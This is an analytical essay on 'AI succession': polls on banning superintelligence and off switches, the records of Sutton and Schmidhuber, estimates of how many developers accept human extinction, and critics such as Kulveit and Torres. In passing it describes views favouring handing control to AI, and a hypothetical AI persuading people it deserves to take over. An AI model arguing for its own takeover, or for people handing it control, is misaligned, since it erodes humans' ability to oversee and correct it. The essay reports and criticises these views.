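| Future of Life Institute | 19–20 Feb 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable, with strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
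| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems? | 86% in favour |
| Labow | 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Mousicos | Late Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 Sept 2026 | Adults | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

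The February question about a ban comes closest to the consent argument, because people who agreed with it were asking for strong public support before anyone goes ahead. Most people evidently don't think about AI the way Sutton does when he asks whether parents would want an off button for a child.

The general pattern in these polls matters more than the exact percentages, which depend on wording. When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%, a majority every time. All these polls surveyed Americans, who are only about 4% of the people succession would affect.

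Many people seem happy for someone to build AI as long as humans stay in charge of it. In a July 2026 survey (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

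The public is less sure who should decide. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, the most popular choices were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies, followed by AI companies. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement among voters about who should regulate AI. But 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who now make many of the decisions.

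### Pope Leo XIV's refusal

The most prominent religious refusal of AI succession is Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". That aim is hardly compatible with accepting the replacement of humans. He signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers in the industrial age.

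The Catholic Church teaches that people are stewards of their lives and not owners, so even a unanimous vote for AI succession couldn't authorise humanity to end itself. People outside the faith have no particular reason to accept this. But the Church has about 1.4 billion members, and a successionist who wants everyone's agreement can't expect to persuade the devout ones by designing a better AI.

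The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström welcomed the encyclical in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, though he thinks the pope has overlooked some of the risks. He hopes that the Church will join a broader alliance against the way AI companies are "gambling with our future".

### What can successionists still answer?

A successionist can point out that future AIs have no vote either, although they may have the most to gain. Similarly, a town often builds too little housing when only existing homeowners vote on it, because the people who would move in have no say.

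This is a reasonable worry about votes in general, but those would-be residents already exist and need somewhere to live, while AIs that nobody has built don't need anything yet. Counting unbuilt AIs' votes would also let developers choose the electorate. One company could plan a trillion minds that would vote for their own creation, and a rival could plan a trillion that preferred human rule. The great-grandchildren of people alive today have no vote either, and replacement would deprive them of their whole lives.

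People built the steam engine and the internet without asking the world's permission, and handloom weavers lost their livelihoods to machines without voting on it. If every change that hurt somebody needed everyone's consent, there would be very little change, so critics of succession can't demand unanimity for everything. They can still demand more agreement when the harm is greater and harder to reverse than it was for the weavers, who could at least look for other work.

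Majorities can also be wrong. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. A successionist might expect opinion on AI to change as much. But those couples needed only each other's consent, and their marriages took nothing from the people who disapproved.

A better answer is that a ban would also make people wait without their consent. Some would gladly merge with machines, and others are dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. But governments could fund AI that finds cures and let volunteers try implants, without giving any machine lasting control.

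## How much weight do these scientists carry, and how many agree with them?

Most Americans oppose anything like succession. Richard Sutton, who endorses it, helped found reinforcement learning, and his admirers could fairly ask why his opinion should count no more than a random voter's. The answer depends on what he is an expert in.

### Richard Sutton's record

Sutton set out his best-known method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. A chess program that uses it can learn from a game before the game ends. If it estimates its chance of winning at 60% and two moves later at only 40%, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains fire in much the same pattern as the errors this method corrects.

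Sutton and Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award, published the standard textbook on reinforcement learning in 1998. Researchers had cited it nearly 80,000 times by March 2025, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025). Sutton's former student David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

Sutton is also famous for "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from 2019. He argued that methods that improve with more computing power, such as search and learning, repeatedly end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, for example, programmers spent years trying to teach computers what masters know, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton for Sequoia Capital, told him that "the bitter lesson" may be the phrase she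 hears most in meetings.

However, the essay's popularity is weak evidence of support for succession. A company can follow the essay's advice about training AIs and still try to keep them under control, as most do.

Sutton has also been right when few people agreed with him. He moved to Alberta in 2003, when AI research was out of fashion and he was in remission from a cancer that he had expected to kill him, and kept working on reinforcement learning. Someone who was right against the consensus once can still be wrong later, so this record doesn't show that he is ahead of the field on succession too, as his admirers may believe. Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes and then spent years promoting huge doses of vitamin C for cancer, which did no better than a placebo in later trials.

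Sutton wouldn't want anyone to defer to him anyway. "There are no authorities in science," he told Amii.

### Jürgen Schmidhuber's record

Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997. It solved a problem with networks that read a sentence one word at a time. To learn from a mistake, such a network has to send a correction back through every earlier step, and the correction usually shrinks on the way. If 90% survives each step, less than 0.003% is left after a hundred steps, so the network can't learn that an early word mattered. They added a memory cell that carries information along almost unchanged, and gates that learn when to write to the cell and read from it. LSTM was one of the leading methods for speech recognition and translation until companies largely replaced it with transformers, the design behind today's language models.

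Schmidhuber is also well known for his disputes over credit. When Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, he published a critique arguing that they had failed to credit earlier researchers. These included himself and Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s. Schmidhuber also says that generative adversarial networks, a method of making realistic images that Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2014, are a version of the curiosity system he described in 1990. Goodfellow has maintained that the two are different.

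Schmidhuber is probably right that the field has neglected some of its early work, though his critics think he claims too much for ideas that only resemble later ones. These disputes over credit hardly matter to the question of succession. If he did anticipate much of modern AI, he deserves some extra trust about where neural networks are going, but that wouldn't make him a better judge of whether superintelligent AIs would leave people alone.

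### What their expertise bears on

Sutton and Schmidhuber know far more than most people about how machines learn, but this doesn't make them experts on whether humanity's disappearance would be a loss. Similarly, a heart surgeon can tell a patient how long he is likely to live with or without an operation, but she has no special knowledge of whether two more years in a hospital bed are worth having.

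Even in Sutton's prediction, only two of the four steps are about AI, his field: that researchers will understand intelligence, and that they will go beyond the human level. The other two, that nobody can act for all of humanity and that power goes to the most intelligent, are about politics and history.

Sutton's technical work could still influence his values. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto propose that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as trying to get as much reward as possible over time. Someone who thinks of human goals this way may find it easier to see a machine as the same kind of being. But a program can maximise a number without feeling anything, and knowing how to build one isn't enough to tell whether it has feelings.

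AI researchers aren't especially reliable forecasters of AI either, and their forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When the 2023 question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, 69 years later, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

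The researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They thought AI would probably take more than ten years to solve a problem as hard as those on the Millennium Prize list, but three years later it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list. Experts' poor record therefore offers sceptics little comfort, since succession might come sooner than experts expect.

Scientific eminence doesn't clearly favor either side. Hinton and Bengio, like Sutton, have Turing Awards, and both have spent years warning about the outcome he asks people to embrace.

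### Sutton and the language models

Most of the AI industry disagrees with Sutton about how to build AI. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that learns continually on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

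Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is that they stop learning. A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned, and companies normally fix them before customers use the model. A model can keep notes about a customer, but after a year of use its weights are the same as on the first day. Sutton found it absurd to claim PhD-level expertise for such a model. He also thinks it is "a big mistake" to train models on artificial data once internet data runs out, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one.

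In mathematics, AI's recent proofs show that he was wrong about expertise. Artificial data also works well there, as it did for AlphaProof.

Sutton can claim some credit, since companies now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. His complaint is also more convincing for ordinary jobs, where a new employee may need months to learn how an office works.

But his case for succession doesn't depend on who wins this argument. He says that researchers will reach superintelligence, but not that they will use his method or do it by a certain date. Language models could therefore succeed without refuting his case, and their failure would do little to support it. If they reach superintelligence, he will have been wrong about the method and will probably have expected it too late, but succession will be closer. If they stall, he can say that the field should have listened to him and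 that succession will take longer. Either way, his view of whether succession would be good stays the same.

### What insiders report

Estimates of how many people in AI agree with Sutton come mostly from conversations. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told David Price for his Wall Street Journal essay that few people think humans should get out of AI's way, but that those few hold positions of great influence. Lanier's impression is useful because he knows many AI researchers, but it isn't based on a count.

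The public record only modestly supports the second half of Lanier's claim. Sutton runs a new company and Schmidhuber advises one in Tokyo, but none of the scientists who clearly endorse succession leads one of the largest AI companies. Larry Page would fit Lanier's description much better, since he and Sergey Brin control most of the votes at Google's parent company, but Page's views are known mainly from other people's accounts of his quarrel with Elon Musk.

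Vox names other powerful people with links to effective accelerationism, Guillaume Verdon's movement. The investor Marc Andreessen listed some of its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. These links are weak evidence that they want AI to replace people, since an investor might adopt the slogan only because he wants faster growth and fewer rules.

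Sigal Samuel's other evidence is the symposium on worthy successors that Daniel Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The guests included staff from major AI companies and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Samuel concluded that this is "not a fringe view". *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that an earlier event, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, drew about 100 people.

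The guest lists show that people at leading companies are interested in the idea, but not how common it is. The New York event was by invitation, so its audience wasn't meant to be typical. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain just a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. If Faggella was even roughly right, the view is rare.

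### Andrew Critch's numbers

Andrew Critch has come closest to giving a figure. He wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He based this on talking to hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

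AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attributes two more specific estimates to him. He thinks about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior. The combined total is between 10%, if the larger group includes everyone in the smaller one, and 15%, if the groups don't overlap, which is at or above the top of his earlier range.

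Critch met the people he talked to through his work and friendships, so they are not a random sample. He is also known for worrying about extinction. People with strong opinions about it may have sought him out, while others may have kept quiet because they expected him to disapprove. Hundreds of conversations would be enough if he had chosen people at random. With 300 people, a result of 10% would then have a margin of error of about three and a half points.

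This could distort the result a great deal. Let *s* be the true share of developers who accept extinction, and suppose they are *r* times as likely as other developers to have a frank conversation with Critch. Then:

share he hears about = *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

| True share | How likely they are to talk frankly, compared with others | Share Critch hears about |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Five times as likely | 9% |
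| 9% | Equally likely | 9% |
| 28% | A quarter as likely | 9% |

Critch's experience would be the same in all three cases. AI Frontiers reports that soon after Michael Druggan argued on X that humanity could pass the torch to AI, he announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of things he had posted about "AI philosophy". Other employees could easily learn from this to keep such opinions private. But many of Critch's colleagues were evidently willing to share theirs with him.

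His figures also cover more than successionists in the usual sense, since he counts people who accept extinction for purely selfish reasons.

AI Frontiers is more concerned about the philosophy of people at AI companies. It says a large fraction of them lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness, minus suffering, no matter who feels it. If AIs could be far happier than people, replacing us might be the best action under this view. But AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the influential people it names would endorse extinction. People often stop short of what their philosophy seems to require. Plenty of utilitarians, for example, keep most of their salary rather than give it away. The number of utilitarians is therefore a poor estimate of the number of successionists.

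### Two reports from San Francisco

Jasmine Sun, a journalist whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, has spent hours talking off the record to researchers at the leading AI companies. Some influential people in AI have told her that they don't mind whether humans stay in charge, or would prefer that humans didn't. One man at a workshop said that others there worried about what would happen to humans, but he worried more that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Another said he was much more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to people next year.

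Sun still doesn't think this view is common at the companies. She has an advantage over Critch because she asked researchers about AI in general instead of waiting for extinction to come up. But she chose whom to talk to, and some were her friends.

Teslo reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, after three weeks in San Francisco. She had overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she didn't think successionism was common. She thought support for handing control to AI was more common, and many people she met regarded control by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Counting them as successionists would make the group look far bigger than it is, since most of them want humans to survive.

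Critch, Lanier, Sun and Teslo all describe the scientists who endorse AI succession as a minority. Their agreement is some evidence, but all four are close to the same small industry and may have heard the same opinions from some of the same people.

### Why the surveys don't help much

AI researchers have answered many survey questions about extinction, nearly all about how likely it is. In the AI Impacts survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power above 10%. Some participants disliked such questions. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, complained that the survey asked people to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

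Estimates of the chance of human extinction don't measure support for succession. A researcher who dreads extinction and another who looks forward to AI successors could both put the chance at 50%.

Another question was how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run, with human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Someone who wanted AIs to replace us could honestly choose that answer, because extinction would be extremely bad for humanity even if it were good for the universe. The survey didn't let respondents say whether they would accept that outcome.

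The survey's questions about loss of power have a similar problem with handover. A permanent, benevolent AI government might count as severe disempowerment, and the answers wouldn't show which researchers dread it and which hope for it.

Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and 16% chose "much faster". That answer doesn't make them successionists, since the question was about humanity's future. Many who chose it probably want cures and cheap energy as soon as possible.

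A more recent survey is slightly more relevant. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These researchers evidently reject Sutton's advice not to hold AI back, so only a minority of the sample can support it. But a researcher can oppose a slowdown for commercial reasons, and one who hopes for a worthy successor might want a slowdown to give people time to build it well.

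No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would approve of succession, but a poll of the public comes closer. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would regard as successes. 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Researchers could answer the same questions, since they are about approval rather than probability, but the questions don't cover a future in which no humans remain.

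A good survey of researchers would describe that case plainly, with conscious and happy AIs and no violence, and include separate questions on whether it would be acceptable and whether anyone should try to bring it about. The wording would need care, because if only 3% of researchers hold a view, a few respondents misreading the question could double the result.

The survey would also need to protect people who fear for their jobs. In one established method, each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the surveyors can still estimate how many respondents hold the view. If 53% say yes, about 6% of researchers hold it. In a survey as large as AI Impacts's, the margin of error would be about four points, which is small enough to distinguish Critch's 1% from his 10%.

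## How do critics explain the appeal of succession, and what harm do they see?

David Price had assumed that people in AI were either optimists who expected to align it or "doomers" who wanted to stop before it killed everyone. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Price then came across people who asked "what's the big deal, anyway?" He called them "cheerful apocalyptics". Their cheerfulness is puzzling, since plenty of people expect machines to take over and are miserable about it, and even a good survey of researchers wouldn't explain why some of them welcome succession.

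### Jan Kulveit's explanation

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gives the most detailed explanation of successionism's appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Memetics treats ideas rather like genes, which spread if they are good at getting copied. Kulveit asks why successionism might spread whether or not it is true.

He starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs also produce a kind of error, which people feel as discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. A smoker who knows that cigarettes kill can relieve it by quitting, but it is easier to decide that doctors are exaggerating. If millions of smokers feel the same discomfort, articles claiming that doctors exaggerate the danger will find many readers.

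Kulveit thinks many AI developers are in a similar position. An engineer may know the basic argument that people would struggle to control minds much more powerful than their own. But she works on making AI more powerful, and she thinks of herself as a good person. She could resign, but she would lose a well-paid job she enjoys.

Kulveit lists four other sources of discomfort. People are sad that machines may make their talents obsolete, they dread extinction, and they don't want to end up on the losing side of history. They have also learned from experience that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings about AI. He expects the pressure to be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI, and to grow as more powerful systems get closer to being built.

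The engineer could relieve all this discomfort by believing that she is a hero, that history is on her side and that the future will be good. She can believe all three if she thinks she is helping to create humanity's inevitable and worthy successor. Some less dramatic beliefs would also relieve it, such as that the risk is small or that responsible people had better build AI before irresponsible ones do. Kulveit regards successionism as one of the less common solutions.

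Kulveit thinks people build pro-succession views from ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to speciesism, Moravec's "mind children" and faith in progress. He also finds traces of Italian Futurism, an early twentieth-century art movement that celebrated speed and violence and had close links to fascism. The investor Marc Andreessen paraphrased the movement's founder in a manifesto about technology. Chatbots may spread some of these ideas too, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can make its users want to protect it. Companies have a reason to train their chatbots not to make such claims.

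### How well does it fit?

Hugo de Garis was horrified by where his own research might lead. He felt the conflict that Kulveit describes, but he found no comforting belief to end his horror.

Jürgen Schmidhuber fits even less well. He chose his goal as a teenager, before he had built anything he could feel guilty about. One of Kulveit's commenters suggests that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness, because they assume progress is good and don't think seriously about what could go wrong. This explanation seems to fit Schmidhuber better, since he talks about his life's work with delight. Another reader, who shared some successionist views, said he had no such guilt to relieve because he didn't work in AI.

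The explanation may work better for handover. Williams reports Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, with even higher support inside the AI companies. Kulveit would expect the belief to be most common among those closest to the work. However, Teslo was new to San Francisco, and the company employee she quotes sounded resigned to her and hadn't persuaded himself that permanent rule by AI would be noble.

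The pattern could also have a simpler cause: people who like the idea of superior machines are more likely to apply for jobs building them. Nobody seems to have asked new employees about succession when they join and again five years later, which could separate the two explanations. If Kulveit is right, those who worry about the dangers and stay should warm to succession over time. If the companies merely attract people who already favor it, employees' answers should hardly change.

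Other critics compare successionism to religion. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Sigal Samuel discussed how the vision borrows from old ideas about salvation and transcendence. The idea of salvation fits uploading well, since uploading offers believers a life after the body dies, but it fits Richard Sutton's view poorly because that view promises nothing to individual people. Sutton and Schmidhuber do offer people a part in a story much larger than their own lives, which many also find in religion.

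Jaron Lanier expressed a similar worry in 2000 in *One Half a Manifesto*, which attacked a set of interlocking beliefs about computers that he called "cybernetic totalism". He thought it could transform human experience more powerfully than any earlier religion or political system, partly because it is "so pleasing to the mind". Sutton's four cosmic stages are pleasing in this way because they fit the whole history of the universe into a few sentences and put computer scientists at the turning point.

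### Kulveit's counter-arguments

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he puts his arguments against it in an appendix. His best argument is that successionists often switch between two claims. They defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. For example, Scott Alexander could accept a galaxy of AIs with art, philosophy and political squabbles, but his view is no reason to expect several companies in a hurry to produce one.

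Kulveit also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some users of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model, became emotionally dependent on it and argued for AI rights, even though the model had not solved ethics. If a more capable AI convinced nearly everyone that it deserved to take over, their agreement would be weak evidence for that claim.

He then argues that people could become much wiser, both individually and together, and should work on that first. If a much wiser humanity later decided to hand over to AI, he thinks, this would be very different from drifting into a handover through competition. One commenter thought this conceded too much, since a successionist can reply that she only ever meant the long run. Another reader, who favours a union of humans and AIs, called the plan unrealistic because countries still fight one another decades after the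 United Nations was founded in 1945, while technology has changed enormously.

The comparison with the United Nations is discouraging, but it seems to support Kulveit's caution, just as a learner driver's slow progress is a reason not to give her a faster car. The reader's fairer objection is that AI succession could still preserve humanity, so many of Kulveit's arguments apply only to versions in which people die out.

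Two of Kulveit's counter-arguments are weak. He says people should be suspicious of anyone who claims to know where history is heading, because every genocidal ideology has made that claim. But opponents of slavery often made it too. He also says that going extinct would betray the generations who suffered to get us here. Marvin Minsky appealed to much the same struggle when he argued for building mind-children, because he thought the struggle would otherwise be wasted.

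### Émile Torres and "pro-extinctionism"

Émile Torres thinks critics like Kulveit see only part of the problem. In October 2026, Torres complained that the term "AI successionism" was misleading, citing Samuel's Vox article and an essay by the mathematician Olle Häggström as examples. Torres shares their alarm about people who want separate AIs to replace humanity, but fears that readers will overlook others in Silicon Valley who want to become the successors themselves by enhancing their bodies or copying their minds into computers.

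Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for any view that posthuman beings should supersede the human species. Some people want posthumans to exist and ordinary humans to continue alongside them, which Torres calls the coexistence view.

| View | Where the new minds come from | Should ordinary humans remain? |
|---|---|---|
| AI successionism | Engineers build them from scratch | Not necessarily |
| Replacement by posthumans | People transform themselves | No |
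| Coexistence | Either | Yes |

Torres argues that coexistence between posthumans and ordinary humans wouldn't last. Posthumans would run the economy and the government, and ordinary humans would have nothing to offer them but would still use land and energy that posthumans could use for other things. Torres therefore expects ordinary humans to die out soon after posthumans take charge, regardless of what anyone intended.

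This worry is reasonable, because someone who refuses to upload her mind won't care much whether the beings who take her land are former humans or new machines. Torres also knows the people involved, and describes in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019.

But Torres's claim that coexistence would fail is a prediction, which is different from a claim about whether people should die out. If a minister's tax cut causes inflation she didn't expect, critics can fairly blame her for it, but they shouldn't call her pro-inflation. The prediction is also uncertain. Posthumans who began as people would have human memories and perhaps human relatives, and with the resources of space available, they would give up little by leaving the earth alone.

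Torres doesn't always keep to the distinction between coexistence and replacement. Torres's examples of pro-extinctionists include Sam Altman, who signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that someone can digitise it, and Dario Amodei, who has written that digital minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out. Torres's evidence suggests at most that Amodei might hold the coexistence view.

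Another example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. Torres quotes him wondering whether humans are "too sad in some ways" to keep around. The question is disturbing, but for now he and Sutton disagree about almost everything important. Sutton wants people to embrace superintelligence, while Yudkowsky wants to stop them from building it under anything like present conditions, so a voter would learn very little about what either would do from a single label for both.

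Critics have made a similar complaint about TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for seven ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Torres says it simply names Silicon Valley's dominant worldview and the history behind it. That history is worth knowing, but people whose ideas have the same origins can still want opposite things, as Catholics and Protestants did for centuries.

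### Does a bad motive make an argument wrong?

Explaining why people believe something can't show that the belief is false. Derek Shiller's case for artificial replacement has the same strengths and weaknesses whatever his motives for writing it.

Motives do matter when people rely on someone's judgment instead of checking the argument. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that succession would be good, and then learns that a well-informed researcher endorses it. If the researcher were impartial, she might have a 60% chance of endorsing it if it would be good and a 10% chance if it wouldn't. Her endorsement should then raise the reader's estimate to 60%:

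(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

Now suppose that guilt about her job gives her a 60% chance of endorsing succession either way. Her endorsement is then not evidence for or against succession, so the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. Kulveit's account is therefore a good reason not to defer to AI developers about succession, but it doesn't justify skipping their arguments.

Several of Kulveit's readers noticed this problem. One commenter thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and said someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about belief in doom and some notes towards an essay on it. He added that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. If he is right, such explanations would weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, so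 readers have reason to be careful about how much they let such essays change their minds.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who fear AI. It notes that earlier generations expected nuclear war, pollution or overpopulation to destroy civilisation, and concludes that demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than supply. The article grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs to be judged separately. However, nobody could have written the article if one of the worst predictions had come true.

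Successionists explain their critics' views in a similar way. Lanier told Price that some AI researchers think a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. A more credible version would appeal to evolution, since ancestors who protected their own families left more descendants. Evolution may well explain why people are attached to humanity, but that doesn't make the attachment a mistake, since evolution also explains reasonable attitudes such as the fear of fire.

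The mind-virus explanation can also make successionism impossible to refute on its own terms. If attachment to humans disqualifies a critic, almost nobody's objection can count, because nearly every human has that attachment. Kulveit's account could make his own position just as hard to refute if he treated every argument for succession as a way of relieving guilt. He partly avoids this because he gives reasons in his appendix that a successionist can answer.

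Neither Sutton nor Schmidhuber seems to have replied publicly to Kulveit or Torres, but both have questioned the motives of people who fear AI. Sutton has talked about who benefits from the fear, and Schmidhuber has suggested that some of these people want attention. These remarks have the same limits as Kulveit's.

### What harm has the idea done?

Critics have documented that some people in AI hold successionist views, but very little harm that those views caused. People from think tanks that shape American AI policy attended the New York symposium on worthy successors, but their attendance doesn't show that they changed any law. Critics don't seem to have produced a case in which a company skipped a safety test, or an official weakened a rule, because somebody wanted AIs to replace people. AI agents did real damage in 2026, but haste and competition could explain that without successionism.

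Critics mostly describe harm they fear could happen. Dan Hendrycks warns in AI Frontiers that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Kulveit thinks successionism gives people "moral cover" for something they would otherwise recognise as evil.

These fears don't require anyone to want people dead. Suppose two managers expect the same benefits from releasing a powerful AI, but the first thinks human extinction would be only a tenth as bad as the second does. If extinction is the only risk they are weighing, the first manager will accept roughly ten times as high a chance of it, though she might be kind and sincerely hope that everyone survives. It would therefore be sensible to ask people who run AI companies how bad they think extinction would be, as well as how likely.

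Joseph Weizenbaum feared a slower harm: people who came to see themselves as obsolete machines would care less about one another. Shannon Vallor worries about a standard that leaves out most of what people value in each other. Such harm could be serious even without superintelligence, but nobody has measured it. A psychologist could begin by having some volunteers read Moravec and others read an unrelated text, then comparing how generously the two groups treat strangers.

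Torres also fears violence, arguing that people who want to hand the world to AI haven't thought enough about how the transition would go when most people don't want it. De Garis had expected a war over the same question. Torres means the argument as a description of what might happen, and supports only debate and persuasion in response.

Critics could add to that danger by exaggerating. Someone who believes that an engineer is plotting to exterminate humanity may feel entitled to attack him. Critics therefore have a strong reason to distinguish people who would accept human extinction from people who want longer lives or a digital copy of themselves, and the word "pro-extinctionist" makes that harder.
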